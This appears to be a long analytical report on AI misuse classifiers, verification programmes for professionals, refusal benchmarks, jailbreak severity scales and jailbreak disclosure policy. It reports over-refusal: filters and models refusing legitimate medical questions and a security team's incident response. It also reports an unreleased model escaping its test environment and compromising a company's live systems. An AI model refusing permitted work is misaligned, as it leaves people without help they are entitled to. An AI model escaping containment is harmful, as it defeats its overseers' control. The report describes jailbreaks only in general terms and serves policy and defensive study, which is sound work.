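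Fable 5.1 was still more likely than Opus 5 to interrupt users. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber abilities, and said it was still working on the classifiers' accuracy. For security work that Fable 5.1 blocks, Anthropic recommends using Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users more permissive filters.

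## Narrowing an over-broad biology filter and verifying professional users

Fable 5's biology filter was even broader than its cyber filter. When the model launched in June 2026, the filter blocked almost every biology request and passed it to a weaker Opus model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and that AI researchers objected when they learned that biology and chemistry questions could go to an older model. Anthropic narrowed the filter two months after launch and has begun giving vetted professionals a version with fewer restrictions.

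### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic made the filter so broad because Fable 5 was unusually good at biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks, and the company's tests suggested it could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. This makes the damage from answering a harmful request very large in the safety margin formula, so even a small chance of harm justifies a block.

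Good and bad uses of biology are also hard to separate. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash, and someone planning a poisoning might ask for help with the same step. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

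Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude filter so that people in fields other than biology could start using it, rather than wait the weeks or months it says a more precise filter would have taken. This seems reasonable, because without the release a biologist would have used an Opus model for everything. A filter that sends only their biology questions to Opus leaves them no worse off.

But that argument depends on the fallback working. When Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on medical questions in July, they received empty refusals, which leave a medical student worse off than an answer from Opus would.

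### The August repair

Anthropic trains this filter from written rules, as it does its Constitutional Classifiers. To fix the filter, staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Anthropic announced the result on August 7.

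This repair started with harmless requests that the filter had blocked, whereas most of the repairs described so far started with a successful attack. The most important new examples were probably also harmless.

In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Users should notice this mostly when they ask everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might be causing a symptom, or when they study biology. Doctors and nurses should also get more help with clinical work.

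In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* defined the 85% figure more narrowly, as the drop in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August version counted all biology fallbacks, including justified ones. If the September version is accurate, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the update helped with harmless but advanced questions. The September announcement also describes the 60% fall in cyber interventions as a 60% fall in false positives, although looser rules account for part of the fall.

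Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but for now it limits those working in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models.

Outsiders could check the update by repeating Okonkwo and colleagues' test, in which Fable 5 refused 17.4% of medical exam questions. If the 85% reduction applied evenly to those questions, the rate would fall to about 2.6%, still several times the rate for the other models they tested.

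The more serious gap is that Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that the filter missed, before or after the update. That share can't be inferred from the fall in fallbacks, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 10 harmful requests or none.

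Anthropic published attack success rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, so it evidently doesn't consider such figures too dangerous to share. The update doesn't give them for the new filter, so while it is good evidence that the old filter was much broader than users needed, it is weak evidence that the new one is as safe.

### Checking who is asking

Better rules help only when a harmless request looks different from a harmful one. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and no filter that reads only the text can separate them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what would help. If $x$ is the text of a request, then

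$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. The first fraction on the right compares how often people with harmful and harmless aims write that text, and it is all a classifier can learn from the words. If attackers copy real researchers' wording, this fraction is close to 1 and the classifier learns almost nothing from the text. The last fraction is the odds before anyone reads the request, which depend on who can send one.

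Verifying users changes the estimated chance that a request is harmful. Suppose 1 in 100 requests of some kind is harmful when sent by the public, but only 1 in 10,000 when sent by vetted laboratories. If the developer blocks any request with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, it should block this kind of request from an unverified user but answer the same request from a vetted laboratory.

Anthropic verifies professional users through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted security teams Opus and Sonnet models with weaker cyber safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals safeguards designed for biological research and development and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed its Mythos access for life scientists with the US government. By September, it had enrolled only the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available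 only to a set of US organisations. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Anthropic describes both programmes as recently expanded and invites organisations to apply for Mythos through either one.

These announcements describe successful applicants as "vetted" and say what kind of work the programmes are for, but they don't list the evidence Anthropic wants from applicants. SecurityWeek says the cyber programme is for authorised security work, which suggests that a team needs permission to test the systems it is working on.

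OpenAI is somewhat more specific about its programme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of friction. The programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. These conditions probably suit a large university or drug company better than a three-person start-up.

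*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes checking AI users the way banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Banks must verify a customer's identity and turn away anyone under sanctions before providing a service, then monitor the customer's transactions for suspicious patterns. The paper argues that earlier proposals for similar checks on AI users were not specific enough to put into practice in biology.

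Monitoring users matters as much as verifying their identity. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A check that only confirmed they were real scientists might have let them through. Someone who was never vetted can also gain access to a vetted user's account.

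By default, Mythos 5.2 has the same 30-day data retention as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers don't want a supplier to hold their unpublished research or a list of their security holes, so Anthropic is building a system that runs the monitoring automatically on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep them.

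### What verified users gain

The difference can be large for a drug designer. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, and designing a molecule that binds well is an early step in developing them. This work, called molecular design, is one of the subjects that Fable still sends to Opus. Two outside organisations tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed for 12 targets, and nearly half of the proteins bound to their targets. Anthropic gives the typical rate in the field as 10–15%.

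Security teams gain tools for finding flaws and working out which are real. The next table compares Mythos 5.2 with the cheaper Opus 5.5, which Anthropic ran without safeguards for this comparison.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Designing protein binders in 24 hours | 85.1% | 82.6% |

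Opus 5.5 comes fairly close to the strongest model, especially at designing proteins. Relaxed filters on an Opus model may therefore be worth more to many professionals than access to the strongest model. The comparison slightly favours Opus, because programme members get a model with reduced safeguards rather than an unprotected one.

Anthropic also offers Mythos inside a narrower product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can use it to scan their own code for vulnerabilities and get suggested patches. They do not get open-ended access to the model. This seems a good compromise for a company that mainly wants its software fixed, but it is little use to someone investigating an unfamiliar attack.

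### The "safety penalty"

Many defenders think these arrangements still leave them at a disadvantage. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, is named for the friction that guardrails meant for the general public add to legitimate security work. If a model refuses to explain a piece of malicious software, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

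In Bianco's main example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails removed when the model escaped its test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Most organisations would have found the switch much harder, since hosting such models is Hugging Face's business.

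Attackers can avoid this problem by choosing a model that refuses less. Bianco argues that defenders used to accept the friction because commercial models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. How convincing this is depends on the task. An open-weight model may be adequate for explaining a suspicious file, but it can't find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to protect those abilities.

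The Hugging Face case is also not clear evidence against filters like Fable's. A refusal can come from the model's training, as it did in the experiments by Borges and colleagues, and rewriting a classifier's rules would not prevent such refusals. Anthropic counts malware analysis as benign in the rules for its cyber classifier.

Developers can reply that they often can't tell a defender from an attacker. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards robust enough to release a Mythos-class model widely and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge, given how many helpful and destructive uses cybersecurity has. A user's own explanation doesn't help much, because anyone can claim to be a penetration tester.

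This is a good reason to be careful with strangers, but a much weaker reason to refuse a hospital's security team that the developer could have vetted in advance. The vetting has to come first because a team that discovers a break-in at midnight can't wait for someone to review its application. Bianco advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. Both are sensible, whatever one thinks of the filters, and a team could measure refusals by running last year's incidents through the model.

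Verification also gives AI companies a good deal of power over their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as helping to decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic turns down could lose business to an approved rival, even if the rival's staff are no better.

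### Measuring both kinds of mistake

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers and testers routinely measured both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. XSTest, an early benchmark used in several of the repair experiments, measures both with 450 prompts that pair harmless requests with similar unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists it as saturated, meaning the best models score too well for it to tell them apart. It can still catch a bad repair, such as the CHASE defender that refused more than half of the safe requests, but it is too easy to show whether a filter like Fable's handles advanced biology well.

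Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1 to compare current models. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques, and it covers 56 models. Every type of harm covered by the harmful requests is also covered by harmless ones, so a model can't do well just by avoiding a subject. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals.

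A single score makes models easy to rank but can hide how they differ. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary average counted refusals twice as much as answers.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 90 |
| Model B | 88% | 94% | 90 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |

Models A and B tie, but a school might reasonably prefer A and a security company might prefer B, so anyone choosing a model should look at the two rates separately.

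The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on a local computer without safety classifiers. A motivated attacker would access them the same way, so this is a fair test of misuse. A company that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter would have a safer system than the index suggests.

A bigger limitation is that Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out areas where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes most of the difficult cases in this debate, so a model could score very well on the index while refusing to help any virologist.

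Scale AI's test focuses on cybersecurity, where such cases are common. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes trying 1,849 human-written prompts on six models in September. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

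An open-weight model had the worst result, producing violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1% (fewer than 19 prompts). This supports Bianco's point that attackers have alternatives, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are as good. An answer can be specific enough to act on and still be much less useful than one from a stronger model.

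Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model protects nobody by refusing to explain how a port scanner works. Security teams and attackers both use port scanners, which find the open connections on a network. A refusal denies help to the developer who asked, while an attacker can go elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for common tools like this one, but it would not justify giving everybody help that no open-weight model can provide.

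Like FAR.AI's ranking, the violation rate doesn't measure over-refusal. Scale therefore also writes requests on the same topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Graders rate what the user asked for before they read the answer, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A user's claim to be a penetration tester doesn't change the rating.

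Scale's figures warrant caution, partly because Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if readers conclude that models need more of it. The 1,849 prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way.

Comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos is another way to measure how much a filter reduces performance. They are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores shows roughly the effect of Fable's extra safeguards on that test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored only 55.8%, even though Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's filter stopped. On a test of agents doing scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable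 5.2 scored 74.6%.

These gaps come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's filters improved between the two versions. They also depend on how many of a test's tasks fall in restricted areas, and the average understates the effect on someone whose tasks all do. But the method is simple, and Anthropic could use it on a set of ordinary laboratory questions to measure how much the biology filter hinders biologists.

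Results should include the date of measurement, whatever the method. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on harmless academic questions, warns that its rates are a snapshot because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

### Waiting for better filters

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had rejected this option for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. It stayed available because the pause applies to new models.

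The decision makes more sense if a broad filter and a delay solve different problems. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic could handle ambiguous biology requests by blocking nearly all of them. But a broad filter does little against a jailbreak that disguises a clearly harmful request, even if the filter is widened to block more biology students.

Delaying a release denies the new model to everyone, including the great majority who never ask about viruses or exploits. For them, a delay has the same effect as a filter that blocks every request. The benefit of delaying also shrinks if another company releases a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards in the meantime. A delay therefore makes most sense when it is short and the developer has a realistic plan for improving the filter.

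Amodei's pause covers general release, so a new model could still go to vetted organisations first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. That would let some defenders prepare before attackers get similar tools. But the verification programmes would then be the only way to use the newest model, so a small clinic or security firm that had not yet joined one would have to wait.

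## Rating and disclosing jailbreaks: the proposed severity scales

When Amazon found a way past Fable 5's filters in June 2026, Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, while US officials considered it serious enough to restrict the model. They had no agreed scale for comparing those judgements. Anthropic has since drafted one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another in November. A good scale would help developers decide which jailbreaks to patch first. It could also help legitimate users, because a developer that can show a jailbreak is minor has less reason to rush out a filter that interrupts their work.

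### Why one patch is not enough

Programmers can often fix a software flaw in one place. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. It was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to log their activity. Log4j's maintainers could write one fix for everybody, although every company using the component still had to install it.

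When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to make its own patch for its own model and filters, and check that the patch doesn't block too many harmless requests. Suppose four companies learn of a jailbreak and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within a month. The chance that all four fix it in that time is only 41%. If the discoverer tells just one company, the other three may not know they have anything to fix.

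Old jailbreaks can therefore stay useful for a long time. FAR.AI adapted most of the techniques in its July ranking from public sources, and combinations of them still broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cheaply. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in who wants them fixed. Someone running a vulnerable program is usually the potential victim and wants the update, while someone running a jailbroken model is the attacker and would rather keep the old version. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it for everyone at once, which is easier than getting millions of people to update their computers. But if the model is open-weight, the developer can't patch copies that attackers have already downloaded.

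### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The levels are 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

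| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Adds little, or needs an expert to pick out the output that works | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
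| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain is high if a jailbreak would help even someone who is already an expert hacker. Ease of weaponization depends on skill at using language models, and is high if the attacker needs very little. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting would be rated low on ease of weaponization, but it could still give an expert hacker something valuable.

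If $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table, the provisional level is

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. The final level can be higher than $L$ but never lower.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the quantity being measured. For example, if a point on any axis means three times as much of whatever that axis measures, a jailbreak with scores $g$ and $b$ is $3^g \times 3^b = 3^{g+b}$ times as bad as the least serious kind. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". It also explains the special rule for zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new still gives them nothing new when it works on a thousand targets, but a plain sum would still add points for those targets.

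Anthropic lists three main reasons for raising a level above the provisional one, and leaves room for others:

- One particular output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others that are still unfixed.

Some discretion is necessary because very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a public trick that saves beginners a little time might score 1, 2, 4 and 4, while a closely guarded technique that helps experts with many kinds of attack might score 4, 4, 2 and 1. Both total 11, but most people would be more worried about the second.

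The discoverability axis is also awkward for setting deadlines. If a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and tells nobody else, its score on this axis is 0. That is accurate at the time, but the score could jump to the maximum as soon as someone posts the technique online. A developer deciding how quickly to repair the flaw should probably also work out what the level would be if the technique became public.

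### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with a hypothetical model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and scores CJS-0.

This seems right for Log4Shell. It also suggests how Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding. Anthropic had shown that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so the capability gain would be close to zero and the level probably 0 as well. Anthropic, a party to the dispute, led the drafting of the scale, which would have settled the dispute in its favour.

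The scale may be sound, but a jailbreak's score depends heavily on what the scorer tries to do with it. A fair score should reflect the most useful thing the jailbreak unblocks, which seems to be what officials worried about with Fable 5. Someone has to search for that use, so a score based only on the examples in the original report will often be too low.

### What happened to the software scale

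Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to describe how bad a software flaw is.

| | CVSS | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Software vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks |
| Range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| Main criteria | How easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability |
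| Owner | FIRST, a nonprofit association of incident response teams | Anthropic, working with partners |
| Stage | Version 4.0 | Early draft |

The biggest difference between Anthropic's scale and CVSS is that Anthropic's measures what a jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do. CVSS measures what a flaw lets an attacker do to a vulnerable machine, so Log4Shell has a base score of 10, the maximum, however many scanners can now detect it.

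CVSS also shows the risks of relying on a severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article on Anthropic's proposal, points out that a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework that includes factors besides severity.

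Another scoring system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. AI developers could make similar estimates for jailbreaks, and may be better placed to do so than software companies. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can search past conversations for a technique and count how often people have used it, whereas a software company usually can't see attacks on its customers' machines.

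The harm from a jailbreak also depends on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that could produce an embarrassing screenshot from a customer service chatbot, but a serious outage if used on an agent that can change a company's live systems without approval. Anthropic's axes describe the technique, so each business would have to adjust the severity rating for its own deployment. Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, because most never made that kind of adjustment with CVSS.

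Even so, developers need a way to set priorities, because they can't fix everything. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. When the article's writer was looking for research on jailbreaks, Fable 5's filter intervened and switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. A developer that patches every minor jailbreak with a slightly broader filter will cause more such interruptions. Neither CVSS nor Anthropic's four axes measure how much a fix disrupts legitimate users, so a developer would have to weigh that separately.

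### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. Both proposals grade the capability that a technique unlocks, whereas CVSS grades a flaw in a particular piece of software.

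Meserole (2026), executive director of the Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had worked on Anthropic's draft. A scale would be considerably more useful if OpenAI and Meta also used it, because a government could then compare reports about most of the leading American models. The Forum's members did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

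0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, already uses a CVSS-like score to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to its March 2026 announcement, *JEF Framework Expansion*. The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but that safety findings need an approach specific to each customer. For example, a violent story might be fine on a fiction site but a serious failure in a homework helper for children.

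Resilient Cyber says the worst outcome would be every company and regulator using a different scale. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to own a common one, because companies will have trouble getting others to trust a scale they maintain for their own models. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in who owns the scale. The point about trust is still good, and it applies to the Forum as much as to Anthropic, because the Forum's members make the models that the scale would rate.

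### Whom to tell, and when

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak would normally tell the developer first and allow time for a fix. The case for this is strong because anyone can use a universal jailbreak within minutes of it appearing online, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated jailbreaks before publishing.

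There is also a good argument for publishing a software flaw that the vendor is slow to fix, because people can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected program. This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. Someone who learns that a chatbot will help make a poison can't stop a stranger from using that chatbot. Prompt injections are more like software flaws in this respect. A user who hears that an email assistant is vulnerable can disconnect it from their email until the company fixes it.

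However, other developers can act on a warning about a jailbreak, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from getting one. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers have to be accepted into these programmes and sign an agreement that forbids disclosure without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it isn't clear that the researcher may tell that company.

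Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a developer is getting better, because they don't know how many serious jailbreaks were reported to it last year or how long it took to fix them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some researchers refuse to sign and instead publish their jailbreaks on social media, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

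Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise in which the prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This looks like a clear improvement on the present agreements. Someone checking a company mainly needs to know that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and when the company fixed it, and researchers could disclose this without releasing the exact prompts, which are mainly what an attacker wants.

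### Anthropic's HackerOne programme

Anthropic already allows most of this for cyber jailbreaks. It launched a programme for Fable 5 alongside its draft scale on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

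They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons because the US government's response to Fable 5 put the company under pressure, not because the risk is smaller. That may be true, but the risks do differ. A software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, while nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen. This is a reason for Anthropic to be stricter about publishing biological jailbreaks, but it isn't a reason to stop a researcher from privately warning Google about one.

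Unlike Anthropic's public challenge in 2025, the programme doesn't pay, which may matter for jailbreaks that take a long time to find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it on the black market.

Most other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme, although Google does pay for reports of prompt injections in its office software. Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues showed in Rapid Response. Both could be right, since a quick filter can stop the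 reported technique while the weakness in the model remains. Even then, being able to stop that technique would be a reason to accept the report.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains this, because a written record that a company knew about a risk could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this influenced SpaceXAI, and understaffing could also explain the lack of a personal reply. If they are right, though, better reporting forms won't help much until the law gives companies a reason to read the reports.

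### Passing the warning on

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would release statistics on how quickly each company had fixed its models, pay the discoverer a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and let the discoverer publish.

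Software has had something like this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports and coordinating repairs among the affected vendors. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, now sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers don't have to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's members also have an agreement to share information about threats and flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use that agreement.

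A clearinghouse would increase the risk of leaks because more people would know about each jailbreak before anyone had fixed it. If 20 organisations receive a report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. A store of working universal jailbreaks would also be very attractive to thieves. To limit leaks, the clearinghouse could test each jailbreak on every company's model itself and send the details only to companies whose models failed.

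The value of secrecy also depends on how new the technique is. 0DIN mentions open-source software for attacking AI models automatically, so an attacker doesn't need a leaked report to get started. Withholding a slight variation on a public technique therefore does little except make the developer look better, but defenders can gain useful time if the developer withholds a new kind of attack or a much stronger attacker model like GPT-Red.

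### Who gives the score

For now, the developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to choose low scores, because companies like to announce that their models have withstood expert attacks. They add that a flaw one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

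Anthropic's draft partly addresses this problem. The total score sets a minimum level, so staff can't calculate a 3 and then lower it to a 2. They can still give low scores on the axes, and capability gain matters most because a zero there ends the scoring. Publishing the criteria at least lets an outside expert dispute a particular score. Anthropic was applying its own scale to its own model when it wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a top-level jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

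Researchers and competitors also have an interest in the score. A researcher may want a high score to gain recognition or a bounty, and a competitor may want a rival's model to have high-scoring jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often it did so. This would expose a habit of scoring too low without revealing any jailbreaks.

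The Forum could also test whether different people reach the same score by giving the same 20 reports to several teams, including some outside the industry, and comparing the levels they assign. If one team often assigns a 1 where another assigns a 3, the scale will not prevent another argument like the one over Fable 5, because each side will cite its own score.

### When the baseline moves

The hardest part of Anthropic's scale is its comparison with what attackers can already do. The comparison makes sense because, if many other models will find a simple flaw for anyone who asks, blocking Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and hinders programmers who want to fix it. Anthropic argues that in such cases it is better to let the model find and fix the flaw.

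But the same comparison can lower standards as models improve. Suppose two companies sell models that, once jailbroken, can find a kind of flaw that no other tool can find. Each jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain because the other company's model can do the same thing. Neither company then has much reason to fix its jailbreak, even though attackers would lose the ability altogether if both did.

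A jailbreak's severity rating therefore depends heavily on whether the baseline includes what other models do only after a jailbreak. If it does, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for everyone. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the least protected model determines how safe frontier AI is overall. That is a reason to improve the weakest model, but on a relative scale, other companies can also use that model to excuse their own jailbreaks.

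The Log4Shell example hides this problem because, after 2021, attackers got easy access to the flaw but defenders also got scanners and a fix. Finding Log4Shell therefore became less dangerous as well as less impressive. These changes don't always happen together. If several models became able to help design a dangerous virus, jailbreaking one more would add little to what attackers could do, but the world would be in far more danger than before the models gained that ability.

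Before Anthropic's draft, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question that common industry practices might help to answer.

One improvement would be to report two scores, one for what the jailbreak adds to existing tools and another for how much harm the ability it unblocks could do given current defences. Log4Shell would now score low on both. The jailbreak that helps with a virus would score low on the first and very high on the second, so governments would know they had a problem with several companies at once.

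FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids the problem by comparing safeguards instead of abilities, so a competitor's weak filter is no excuse for having one.
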